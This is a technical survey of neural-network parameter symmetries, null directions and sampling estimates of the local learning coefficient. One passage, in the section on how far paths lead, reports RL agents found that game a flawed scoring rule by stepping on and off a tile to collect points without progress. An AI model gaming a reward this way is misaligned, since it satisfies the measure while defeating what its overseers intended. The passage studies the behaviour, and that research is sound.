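For 60,000 digit images with ten outputs each, JJᵀ has 600,000 rows and would take up 1.4 terabytes. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) avoids this by splitting the data into batches. A direction is null for the whole dataset exactly when it is null for every batch, so the method projects onto the null space of each batch in turn and repeats the cycle. With 32 images per batch, the matrices to invert have 320 rows, and storing all the inverses takes about 0.8 GB. Each cycle takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. The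 error shrinks by a constant factor per cycle, but it shrinks slowly if different batches impose nearly the same constraints. The paper applies the method to vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

Projecting random vectors onto the null directions also estimates how many there are. The average fraction of a vector's squared length that remains equals the fraction of directions that are null, which is 10.4% if 69,706 of 669,706 are null.

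Some methods apply the projection to each layer separately, as *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) does to protect what a network has already learned. This takes less computation, but it misses directions that change two layers at once, including the rescaling of a ReLU neuron.

### Functional dimension

The null directions depend on the probe inputs. For the single neuron with positive w, J has rank 0 if all the inputs are negative and rank 1 once the inputs include a positive one. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension of a parameter as the highest rank that J can reach on any finite set of inputs where the derivatives exist. Subtracting the functional dimension from p gives the number of independent directions that are null for every such input.

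Their example has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, a ReLU output and seven parameters. For some weights, the function is determined by five numbers: the positions of two bends, two independent slopes and a constant level. Its functional dimension is therefore 5, and the two null directions are the rescalings. For other weights, the first neuron is active only where the output neuron is off. The function is then zero up to one bend and rises with one slope after it, so it has functional dimension 2 and five null directions.

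A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space. With d inputs, d + 1 suitably placed points in a region usually give all the information the region can provide. A complete test would need such points in every region, but a large network has far too many regions for that. In their experiments on random networks, Grigsby and colleagues used 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible functional dimension. For the 784-512-512-10 network, this would mean 67 million inputs.

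Smaller samples are still useful for comparison. If the rank of J rises when we add inputs from outside the training set, some null directions existed only because the training set was limited.

### Known generators and the cut-off for zero

Each architectural symmetry gives an explicit vector at the current weights. For a ReLU neuron, the vector contains the neuron's incoming weights and bias, its outgoing weights with reversed signs, and zeros elsewhere. For a basic attention head, any d × d matrix X gives the generator (XW_Q, −XᵀW_K), and the d² matrices with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0 give a complete set. We remove these directions by computing perpendicular unit vectors that span them and subtracting each null vector's projection onto that span. In the network trained on 60,000 digit images, this reduces the null space from at least 69,706 dimensions to at least 68,682.

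The number to subtract is the rank of the list of generators, evaluated at the current weights. This rank can be smaller than the dimension of the symmetry group because some generators may be zero or linearly dependent there.

The known generators also help decide which eigenvalues count as zero. Multiplying J by one of them should give zero apart from rounding error, so the size of the result shows how precise the computation is. In single precision, rounding alone can produce eigenvalues of about 10⁻⁷ times the largest one. Double precision reduces this error.

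If the eigenvalues decrease without a gap, the cut-off is a choice of scale, even with a lower floor. A direction with loss κx² affects a Bayesian learner only once the number of data points n is well above 1/κ, so a cut-off at κ corresponds to a learner with roughly 1/κ data points.

Huang and colleagues count a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is below a fixed fraction of the largest one, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. The result depends on how the neurons are scaled. For example, if a network has one neuron with weights (100, 0.01), whose eigenvalue is about 20,000, and another with weights (1, 1), whose eigenvalue is 4, a relative cut-off of 10⁻³ wrongly counts the second neuron's curved direction as flat. Balancing incoming and outgoing weights before computing the eigenvalues avoids this error.

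To compare different networks, Huang and colleagues instead set the cut-off by its effect on the outputs. They count a direction as flat if a step along it of 1% of the weight vector's length raises the function-matching loss by at most 0.05. In convolutional image classifiers, the fraction of flat directions grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. These trends held for other tolerances, so they are more reliable than the count at any one tolerance.

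### Following a direction

For K = (wq)², every direction at the origin is in the null space, but the loss is flat only along the two axes. The rescaling generator is zero there, so the second step removes nothing. The axes can be distinguished from the diagonal only by testing each direction, since moving along the diagonal to (t, t) raises the loss to t⁴.

We cannot detect the problem from the size of this increase. For K = (wq − 1)², a step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) also increases K by exactly t⁴, although that direction is flat. We see the difference only when we try to return to zero loss.

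Huang and colleagues repeat the following cycle:

1. Take a small step along a null direction.
2. Lower the function-matching loss with a few steps of gradient descent.
3. If the loss is still above a threshold, reject the step, shorten it and recompute the null directions. Otherwise continue from the new point.

On the hyperbola, a step to (1.1, 0.9) needs only a small correction, to about (1.104, 0.905), and the path can continue from there. At the crossing, gradient descent from (0.1, 0.1) goes straight back to the origin, but from (0.1, 0.05) it reaches about (0.087, 0) on the first axis. The null space there has one dimension instead of two, matching the dimension of that part of W0.

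A program that accepts any loss below 10⁻³ would wrongly count the diagonal as flat, because the loss at (0.1, 0.1) is only 10⁻⁴. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent needs about 25,000 steps to lower it to 10⁻⁸. A safer test is the ratio of the full correction's length to the step's length, which goes to zero for a flat direction as the step gets shorter. On the hyperbola, this ratio is about 5% for t = 0.1 and halves when t halves. On the diagonal, it never falls below 71%, because the distance to the nearest point of W0 is always 71% of the step's length.

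*Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier method that allows only corrections perpendicular to the step, so that they cannot undo the step. At (t, t), the gradient has no perpendicular component, so the method makes no correction and the loss stays at t⁴.

At many optima, the third step only confirms the first. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that the null directions at a non-singular point of the zero-loss set are exactly those tangent to the set. A quick check is to change all the weights slightly at random and compute the rank of J again. If the rank stays the same, every null direction is flat on the probe inputs. For the output wq, the rank is 0 at the origin but 1 nearby, so the null directions at the origin need further testing.

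Each direction also needs to be tested with both signs. For example, the optima of the two duplicate ReLU neurons with fixed outgoing weights form a segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a path that starts at one end can only move toward the other.

### How far the paths lead

Huang and colleagues also steer their paths towards networks with chosen properties. They take the gradient of the desired property and multiply its component along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λᵢ/μ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue and μ is the cut-off. This keeps the flat components and suppresses the others. Solving one linear system gives the scaled gradient without computing the eigenvectors.

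Steering the vision transformer away from its original internal representations changed its weights by only 1.3% of their length and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But by a standard similarity measure, its representations became less similar to the original ones than an untrained network's are. Most of the available null directions exist only because there were just 512 probe images, but the small loss of accuracy shows that this path also roughly preserved the classifications of images outside the probe set.

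Recurrent tanh networks trained to store three bits gave a clearer example of different behaviour. The original networks stored each of the eight combinations as a fixed pattern of activity. After an unsteered walk, one network's activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, but its accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Some steered networks lost the stored bits during longer delays or recovered less well from disturbances, so the paths preserved the function only on inputs like the probes.

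The same method can preserve a reward instead of the outputs. Huang and colleagues started from ten agents that followed a race track as intended and searched for different behaviour that earned the same reward under a flawed scoring rule. Three of the ten searches ended with an agent that repeatedly stepped on and off one tile to collect points without making progress.

### Learning a whole symmetry

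Unlike a path, which has a single starting point, a symmetry moves every parameter in a region, and its transformations combine consistently. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) extracts generators for symmetries that a network has learned from its data, and *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2024) extends the search to nonlinear transformations. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao and colleagues) applies this approach to the weights.

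Let a(g, w) be the parameter that results from applying the group element g to w. As g leaves the identity, a(g, w) starts to move with some velocity v(w), which is the generator at w. Zhao and colleagues prove that a smooth action of a connected group preserves the outputs if and only if

J(w)v(w) = 0 at every w.

This is the null-direction condition, but it applies to the whole parameter space.

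The condition does not ensure that transformations combine correctly. Take the map a(t, w) = w + t + t², where combining two transformations should add their values of t. It has the constant generator 1, like an ordinary shift. But applying t = 1 twice gives w + 4, whereas applying t = 2 once gives w + 6. The error appears in the velocity, which is 1 + 2t at time t instead of 1.

Their method learns the group and its action together. Each generator of the group is a small matrix h of length one, and the group elements are products of matrix exponentials exp(th). A neural network b turns group elements into weight changes through

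a(g, w) = w + b(g, w) − b(I, w),

so the identity I never changes the weights. Gradient descent adjusts both h and b to reduce two main loss terms:

- The invariance term is the average of |J(w)v(w)|². It penalises generators that change the outputs.
- The composition term compares two velocities. One is the velocity of a(g, w) as g changes in the direction hg, and the other is the generator at the point already reached, v(a(g, w)). The term is their average squared difference.

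Both terms would be zero if the generators were zero, so another penalty keeps the generators' average size near a chosen value. If there are several generators, a further penalty penalizes those that move the weights in the same way. The full version of the method also tests finite transformations directly.

If the errors in the two conditions are at most ε₁ for invariance and ε₂ for composition, a finite transformation of length ℓ changes the outputs by at most (ε₁ + Mε₂)ℓ, where M bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. These bounds must hold along the whole path, and finding small errors at sampled points does not ensure that they do.

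### Results on small networks

Zhao and colleagues trained each action with five random seeds. Success required, among other conditions, output errors below 0.1% and composition errors below 1%.

| Network | Weight change | Output error | Composition error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear | 5.3% | 0.047% | 0.37% | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 3.7% | 0.087% | 0.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Sigmoid, one chosen input | 12% | 0.005% | 0.04% | 5 of 5 |
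| Sigmoid, two chosen inputs | 6.4% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 4 of 5 |
| Tanh, first and last layers | 1.5% | 0.096% | 0.33% | 2 of 5 |
| GELU, first and last layers | 1.5% | 0.107% | 0.44% | 2 of 5 |

The learned generators matched known symmetries in the linear and ReLU networks. The method succeeded less often in the tanh and GELU networks, where it had to coordinate changes in two layers separated by a fixed layer. These two networks had 96 adjustable weights, and their 24 inputs with two outputs each imposed at most 48 constraints, leaving at least 48 null directions. The learned action follows only one curve through this space.

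For sigmoid networks with one chosen input, adding the velocity conditions to the tests of finite transformations reduced the composition error from 0.31% to 0.04%. The output error was already only about 0.01%, so the main benefit was better consistency between transformations.

A simpler method, which recovered whole groups, assumes that the generator has the form v(w) = Aw + c, so that J(w)v(w) = 0 is linear in the unknown entries of A and c. Zhao and colleagues sampled 512 sets of weights with four inputs each and solved all the equations together. They found groups of dimension 4 and 8 in linear networks and 3, 6 and 8 in ReLU networks, exactly matching the known symmetries. The dimensions were the same for cut-offs of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ because a large gap separated the zero values from the others. Zhao and colleagues also reconstructed the generators as exact fractions and verified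 them algebraically.

This method has p(p + 1) unknowns, so it suits only small networks. The largest network tested had 18 weights, and the digit classifier would require about 450 billion unknowns. The method also finds only symmetries that have the same linear formula for all weights, which excludes hidden symmetries and most data-dependent ones.

### From a subnetwork to the whole

In a large network, the search has to be limited to subnetworks. Zhao and colleagues prove that a symmetry of a subnetwork is also a symmetry of the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the subnetwork's weights only through the subnetwork's output. Suppose a neuron with incoming weight w feeds two outputs through weights q₁ and q₂. Doubling w and halving q₁ preserves the first output but doubles the neuron's contribution to the second. The subnetwork must therefore include both outgoing weights.

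In a ReLU network with 88 weights, searching only the 10 weights attached to one neuron produced changes to the full network's output that were 5.8 times smaller than those from searching all 88 weights, for similar weight changes.

They then applied the method to pretrained Pythia language models. For a 16-token passage, the edit to Pythia-1B changed the incoming weights of one neuron and compensated by changing the outgoing weights of 16 others. The selected weights changed by a median of 0.07%. The edit changed the output scores by 1.5 parts per million, compared with 193 for random edits of similar size and 74 for edits without the compensation.

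For Pythia-160M and eight tokens, the advantage was much smaller. Learned edits changed the scores by 0.9 parts per million and random ones by 3.1.

These experiments show that the method works inside a pretrained transformer, but they did not find a new kind of symmetry. The explicit formula for data-dependent symmetries solves the same problem, and its edits changed the Pythia-1B scores by 1.4 parts per million, about as much as the learned edits did. Zhao and colleagues also chose in advance which neurons could change. Learning symmetries is more useful where no formula exists, but the evidence for that case comes only from small networks.

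### When the search is provably hard

Computing a null space takes polynomial time, though it may be impractical for a large model. Finding the nearest parameter with additional flat directions can be much harder. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons.

It is easy to decide whether such a network can lose neurons without changing its function. The procedure removes the neurons that are superfluous in Sussmann's sense. It drops constant neurons after adding their output to the output bias, merges duplicates by combining their outgoing weights, and drops any neuron left with zero outgoing weights. The number of neurons left is the smallest that can compute the function. Farrugia-Roberts calls this number the rank of the parameter. Sorting the h neurons finds the duplicates in time proportional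 to h log h.

Trained networks rarely have exactly equal neurons, so it is more useful to check whether a low-rank network lies nearby. Farrugia-Roberts asks whether changing each weight by at most ε can reduce the rank to r or less. This problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

The difficulty already appears with one input, where each neuron's incoming weight and bias are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Neurons can merge if their points can all move to a common location without changing any coordinate by more than ε. Reducing the rank to r then means covering all the points with r squares of side 2ε. Farrugia-Roberts shows that an algorithm for this covering problem could solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true.

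A fast greedy method gives an upper bound. It goes through the neurons in order and adds each one to an existing group if it lies within ε of that group's first member. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two neurons have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1 and 1.15. The method keeps them separate because their incoming weights differ by 0.15, although moving each weight by only 0.075 would make them equal. Its running time is at most proportional to h².

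NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The proof uses weights chosen so that finding the best merges amounts to solving a logical puzzle, and there is no evidence that training produces such weights. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also hard in the worst case but often easy on real data. The greedy method can also give useful answers. If it finds a bound of 50 for a network with 100 neurons, then a network that needs only 50 lies within ε of it. If it finds a bound of 100, there may still be a smaller network within ε that the method missed.

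How often trained networks lie close to compressible ones is an open empirical question. Farrugia-Roberts cites experiments in which many neurons had weak or correlated outputs and researchers could remove them with little effect. But a smaller network may match the original network's outputs only on the relevant data, or may do so with very different weights, so a network can be compressible in practice even if no low-rank parameter is nearby.

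## Estimating the learning coefficient of a trained network

Exact formulas for λ cover few networks, and counting symmetries gives only an upper bound. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They move the weights at random around the trained parameter and measure how much the loss rises on average.

### The estimator

Let w* be the trained parameter and Lₙ(w) the average loss on n training examples. The method of Lau, Murfet and Wei draws parameters w with a probability density proportional to

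exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The first term is a tempered posterior with the exponent β below 1, so the draws spread more widely than under the ordinary posterior. The second term acts as a spring of strength γ that holds the draws near w*. With β = 1/log n, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w*)).

For a quadratic bowl, this estimate is p/2. Suppose the loss rises by ½hx² at distance x along each of p perpendicular directions, with a separate curvature h > 0 for each. Without the spring, x has density proportional to exp(−½nβhx²), so it is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh). The average rise in loss along this direction is ½h times the variance, or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any curvature, and summing over the p directions gives p/2.

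A similar cancellation gives λ at a singularity. If the volume of parameters with loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss K of a random draw has a density proportional to K^(λ−1)·exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the mean is λ. When the multiplicity m is above 1, the logarithm in the volume law makes the estimate too low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives this error as proportional to 1/log(nβ). For the loss (xy)², with x and y between −1 and 1, the estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.5 at nβ = 10,000, which corresponds to about 117,000 examples.

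Setting β = 1/log n makes the average of nLₙ(w) approximately equal to the free energy, because the average exceeds nLₙ(w*) by about λ/β and the free energy exceeds it by about λ log n. Watanabe proved that the estimate is then unbiased in the limit of large n, provided that the draws come from a bounded neighbourhood where no optimum has a lower loss or a smaller λ than w*. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the random choice of training data adds an error of the order of √(λ/(2 log n)). With a million examples, this error is 27% of λ when λ = 1/2 and 0.6% when λ = 1,000.

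There is no such theorem for the spring term, which makes distant parameters improbable but does not exclude them. If γ is fixed, a distant optimum with a lower loss or a smaller λ eventually dominates the average as n grows. *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures that the spring version gives the local λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leaves the conditions and the proof to future work.

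The spring also changes the result at finite n. It reduces the variance in a quadratic direction to 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

½·nβh/(nβh + γ).

This contribution is close to 1/2 if h is far above γ/(nβ), close to zero if h is far below it, and exactly zero for a flat direction. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes the sum of these contributions as half a "soft rank".

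### Langevin sampling

Drawing from this density directly is impossible for a large network. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added random noise. It starts at w* and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples, and record its average loss and gradient at the current w.
2. Move each weight by −(ε/2)·nβ times its gradient, where ε is the step size.
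3. Move each weight towards its value in w* by εγ/2 times the difference.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to each weight.

After the run, one discards the early losses, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. Each step of the run takes about as much compute as a training step.

In the quadratic bowl, each step multiplies the distance x by 1 − a, where a = ε(nβh + γ)/2, and then adds noise. The variance of x settles at the correct value divided by 1 − a/2, so the estimate is slightly too high, and the chain of draws diverges if a reaches 2. The variance takes about 1/a steps to settle, and stopping earlier makes the estimate too low. The step size must therefore be small enough for the steepest direction, and the chain must run long enough at that step size for the shallowest direction to settle.

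| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The chain has not spread out, and λ̂ is too low | The chain overshoots, and λ̂ is too high or infinite |
| Number of steps | λ̂ is too low | Wasted computation |
| Spring γ | The chain can wander to a lower loss, and λ̂ can be negative | The spring outweighs the loss |
| nβ | The chain can cross into another basin | The chain moves slowly, and λ̂ is noisy |

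*The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends running the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and in its own experiments averages only the last 10% of the steps. For the step size, it borrows a check from exact samplers, which accept or reject each step with a probability that depends on its numerical error. This probability should average between 0.9 and 0.95, and a lower value calls for smaller steps. (The paper's guide gives the correction the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

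With the published settings, the spring often seems to have little effect. For the image classifier ResNet18, the paper used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and runs of up to 3,000 steps. A direction held only by the spring needs about 2/(εγ), or 10 million, steps to settle. In 3,000 steps, the noise moves a weight by only about 0.024, so the length of the run determines how far the chain goes. With 50,000 training images, directions with a curvature well below 0.4 also don't settle in that time, and each contributes much less than 1/2 to the estimate.

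### What symmetries do to the sampler

λ is the same all along an orbit, but the best settings for the sampler are not. On the single neuron's curve, the curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), so the largest stable step is 50 times smaller at the second point. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors that spanned eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates agreed. But this required a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size, and the experimenters set it by hand from the known scale factors. For an ordinary trained network, these factors are unknown.

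Adaptive samplers use the gradients to set step sizes. The RMSProp version of SGLD divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, so its step becomes ten times larger, whereas an exact correction would make the step a hundred times larger. For the single neuron, RMSProp reduces the factor of 50 between the two points to about 5.

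The penalty that keeps the sampler near the trained weights is not invariant under rescaling either. With γ = 1, it lets each weight move by about 1, whether the weight is 10 or 0.1.

Orbits can also extend to infinity, where the loss becomes steeper. For (wq)², a gradient step from (t, t) ends farther from the origin than it started if t exceeds √(2/(εnβ)). The next step overshoots by even more, and the chain diverges. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the gradient of a deep linear network's loss also grows faster than linearly. Earlier work proved that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges under this condition. The usual convergence theorems do not cover such losses, so they cannot explain why short runs near an optimum often give good estimates.

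Crossings are hard to sample because they take up little space. For (xy(x + y))², λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the three lines of optima. At nβ = 10,000, the region that gives the smaller value extends only about 0.2 from the origin. A chain that starts on one of the lines at a distance of 1 may not reach this region, so its estimate depends on how long it runs.

### The deep linear benchmark

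*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compared SGLD with an exact full-gradient sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The estimates were almost identical for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using batches made little difference, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets. Both estimates could still be wrong, because nobody has calculated λ for such a network.

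Deep linear networks allow a stricter test because there are exact formulas for their learning coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* found that its estimates agreed closely with these formulas for networks of up to 100 million parameters. But it made the estimates at randomly generated optima, while the formulas give the smallest λ of any optimum, which can be lower than the local value.

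Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this mismatch by constructing optima whose local λ they could calculate. In their "special" optima, every weight matrix starts with ones in the first r diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. Many sheets of W0 meet at such a point, and λ takes its smallest value. In their "generic" optima, the ones are in random positions, with at most one in each row and column, and λ is found by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. They then applied a random element of the network's symmetry group to both kinds of optimum, which makes the weights look more realistic without changing λ.

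| Group of networks | Layers | Width of every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Generic optima, up to about 10,000 parameters | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| Special optima, about 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| Special optima, about 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| Special optima, about 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| Special optima, about 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

One study compared five samplers: plain SGLD, versions of SGLD modelled on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, one with momentum (SGHMC), and one that also adjusts its friction to keep the temperature constant (SGNHT). For each estimate λ̂ of the true learning coefficient λ, it computed the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ.

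Every sampler had an average relative error close to zero at some step size. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because small steps give estimates that are too low and large steps give estimates that are too high, so the average error has to cross zero at some step size. In a real network, that step size is unknown. The width of the range of good step sizes is more informative. This range was widest for the RMSProp and Adam versions, whose errors also varied less between networks. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero.

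Many applications only require knowing which of two values is larger, for example whether λ rose during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often each sampler ranked a pair of networks correctly. The RMSProp and Adam versions again did better over a wider range of step sizes.

They recommend RMSProp because its failures are easy to notice. When the step is too large, its estimates jump far above p/2, the theoretical maximum, and the recorded losses show large spikes. The Adam version gets worse gradually, without a clear sign of failure. On single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where the true λ is unknown, RMSProp gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not.

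Every sampler's estimates varied more at special optima than at generic ones. Plain SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient at special optima but was accurate at generic ones, whereas the RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at generic ones. Two estimates made with the same settings can therefore differ partly because of the sampler.

The benchmark leaves out the hardest singularities because deep linear networks are only "mildly singular". It therefore doesn't test whether a sampler would detect a crossing that lowers λ further, as a crossing of three lines does.

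### Noise in the measured loss

The estimate multiplies a small difference between two losses by a large number. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the loss at w* changes λ̂ by 72. Estimating λ from the variance of the loss over the draws avoids using the loss at w*. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² gives λ.

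However, measuring each loss on a small batch adds variance from the differences between batches. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, removes this added variance by measuring the loss at each retained parameter on N independent batches. Cai uses the spread within each group of N measurements to estimate the noise variance left in the group's average, then subtracts this estimate from the variance between the group averages. This gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the noiseless loss along the chain.

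In five small networks learning handwritten digits, batch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. From then until epoch 100, the uncorrected values fell in all five networks, while the corrected values rose again. The corrected values showed this early fall and late rise in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and spring strength, with four strengths tested.

Cai's correction does not remove the noise in the gradients used to update the chain, and this noise makes the draws spread too far. If the gradient of one example has standard deviation s in some direction, batches of m examples add (εnβs)²/(4m) to the intended variance of ε in each step. With s = 1, the added variance is about 0.05% of ε for the ResNet18 settings and 5% for the largest deep linear networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

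Both estimates are also inaccurate if w* is not a minimum of the loss. For a loss with constant slope g and no curvature, once the chain has converged, Cai's formulas give −(nβ)²|g|²/γ for the usual estimate and +(nβ)²|g|²/γ for the variance estimate. At nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.0001 gives estimates of −1 and +1.

### Estimates for language models

By 2026, researchers had applied these methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B at all 154 published training checkpoints. They found that with the standard spring, the draws move each weight by several times its size, which changes the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to preserve the predictions leaves the loss almost no influence on the draws. In the formula for a quadratic bowl, the spring strength γ is then far above nβh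 in every direction, so λ̂ is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian and is no longer a count of directions.

They instead measured each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, and allowed only draws that preserved the predictions. They also replaced the training loss with a function-matching loss, the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. They measured each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers separately.

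As a test, they compared these measurements with a circuit they had identified by experiment, in which certain components help the model match brackets. Between checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about individual components than a correlation of 0.51 would normally be.

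### Reading the order of vanishing from the Fisher matrix

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, June 2026) proposes a test that distinguishes dead directions from sloppy ones without sampling. To derive the test, suppose that moving a distance t from an optimum along a direction changes the network's output by t^k·g(x), and let G be the average of g(x)². If we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the excess loss is ½G·t^(2k). The Fisher information along the direction is the average squared derivative of the output with respect to t, which is k²G·t^(2(k−1)). The logarithm of the Fisher information plotted against log t therefore has slope 2(k − 1).

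The single neuron with target zero gives an example with k = 2 along the path w = q = t. Its output is t²·ReLU(x), whose derivative with respect to t is 2t·ReLU(x). With the input distribution used earlier, the Fisher information along the path is 4t², which is 0.04 at t = 0.1 and 0.0004 at t = 0.01. The log-log slope is 2, so k = 2 and the direction contributes 1/(2k) = 1/4 to λ.

But λ at this point, where the two axes of optima cross, is 1/2. The difference can be much larger in a wide network. If the neuron has 784 standard Gaussian inputs, 10 outputs and no bias, and all other weights stay fixed, λ is 5. Scaling the neuron's weights up together from zero still gives k = 2.

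Shirodkar's theorem has three conditions:

- Only one direction is degenerate, and the Fisher information in all perpendicular directions stays well above zero.
- The direction's leading effect on the log-probabilities is not a combination of the first-order effects of other directions.
- The log-probabilities have a well-behaved power series in t.

A mixture of two Gaussians violates the second condition where its components merge, because moving their means apart has the same leading-order effect as increasing their variance. With unequal weights, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix then falls as t⁸ instead of t². The Fisher information along the chosen direction still falls as t², so one has to know the direction in advance.

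Even under the three conditions, the result may describe only a slice through the parameter space. For the loss u⁶ + a²u², moving along u at a = 0 gives k = 3 and a contribution of 1/6. At any nonzero a, the loss grows as u² near u = 0. The full two-parameter loss has λ = 1/2 at the origin. Shirodkar reports the same two values, 1/6 and 1/2, for a two-parameter model that meets all the conditions.

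Measurements taken during training can also give a wrong k. Software often uses gradients of the training loss in place of the true Fisher information, and these gradients contain the network's error as a factor. In the example with target zero, the error is proportional to t², so the squared gradient falls as t⁶. The plot is still a straight line, but its slope of 6 gives the wrong value k = 4.

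Shirodkar's *Measuring Dead Directions* (July 2026) starts from a fixed checkpoint and moves the weights artificially, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. A detector first proposes a direction in which a layer's inputs or backpropagated gradients hardly vary. For small vision transformers trained from scratch, the method gave k = 3.00 with a squared ReLU (predicted 3) and 2.02 to 2.03 with GELU (predicted 2). For linear networks with three, four and five layers, where k should equal the depth, it gave 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

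A curved symmetry orbit can look like a singularity with k = 2, because a straight step along its tangent changes the output in proportion to t². Shirodkar distinguishes the two by the size of the Fisher information. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the Fisher information was 10,000 to a million times smaller along rotations of attention heads than along ordinary directions. This test fails for the single neuron, where moving from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) gives a Fisher information of 4t², the same as at the crossing. To tell the two apart in this case, one has to follow the curve itself, as in the previous section.

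The method finds nothing if no singularity has formed, which Shirodkar says is usual during language-model pretraining. It also misses any direction its detector does not propose. Shirodkar still recommends sampling for wide deep linear networks, where the method cannot in general combine the values of k into λ.

### What an estimate at finite n can show

A low estimate does not show that a network has singularities, because sloppy models give low estimates too. For example, a quadratic bowl with ten curvatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10⁻⁹ has λ = 5, but the estimate is 2.25 when nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1.

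Even without a spring, the estimate may not be close to the limit. For x⁴ + 0.01x² and 90,000 examples, λ is 0.5 and the effective coefficient λ(n) is 0.46, but the estimate is 0.36. Setting β to 1/log n makes nβ only about 7,900, so the estimate depends on larger values of the loss than the ordinary posterior does.

Repeating the estimate at several values of nβ shows whether it changes with scale. For x⁴ it stays at 0.25, while for x⁴ + 0.01x² it rises from about 0.25 to 0.5 as nβ increases. A constant value over a wide range shows that the loss behaves like a singular one at those scales, which is also consistent with theories of approximate flatness. It doesn't rule out a small quadratic term that would matter only at larger nβ. In Vaintrob's network with target zero, for instance, the sampled estimates kept growing with n.

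A more direct test is to compare the loss with its quadratic approximation on the same draws, as Ji and colleagues did. Any difference must then come from higher-order terms. They conclude that it comes from the quartic part of the loss, and arises when the sampler leaves the region where predictions stay the same. A standard estimate that differs from the soft rank may therefore reflect draws that changed the network's function rather than a singularity at the trained weights.

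Shirodkar's results also suggest that practical estimates depend mostly on curvature. Across networks trained with seven optimizers, a soft count of the Fisher eigenvalues had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with sampled estimates for individual blocks, compared with 0.29 for a plain count of ranks or inactive units.

Estimates can still be useful for comparing networks. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, ResNet18 had lower estimates and higher test accuracy when trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. The paper kept the sampler's settings the same within each comparison. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds that estimates for models trained with different settings are comparable if they all use the same loss function.
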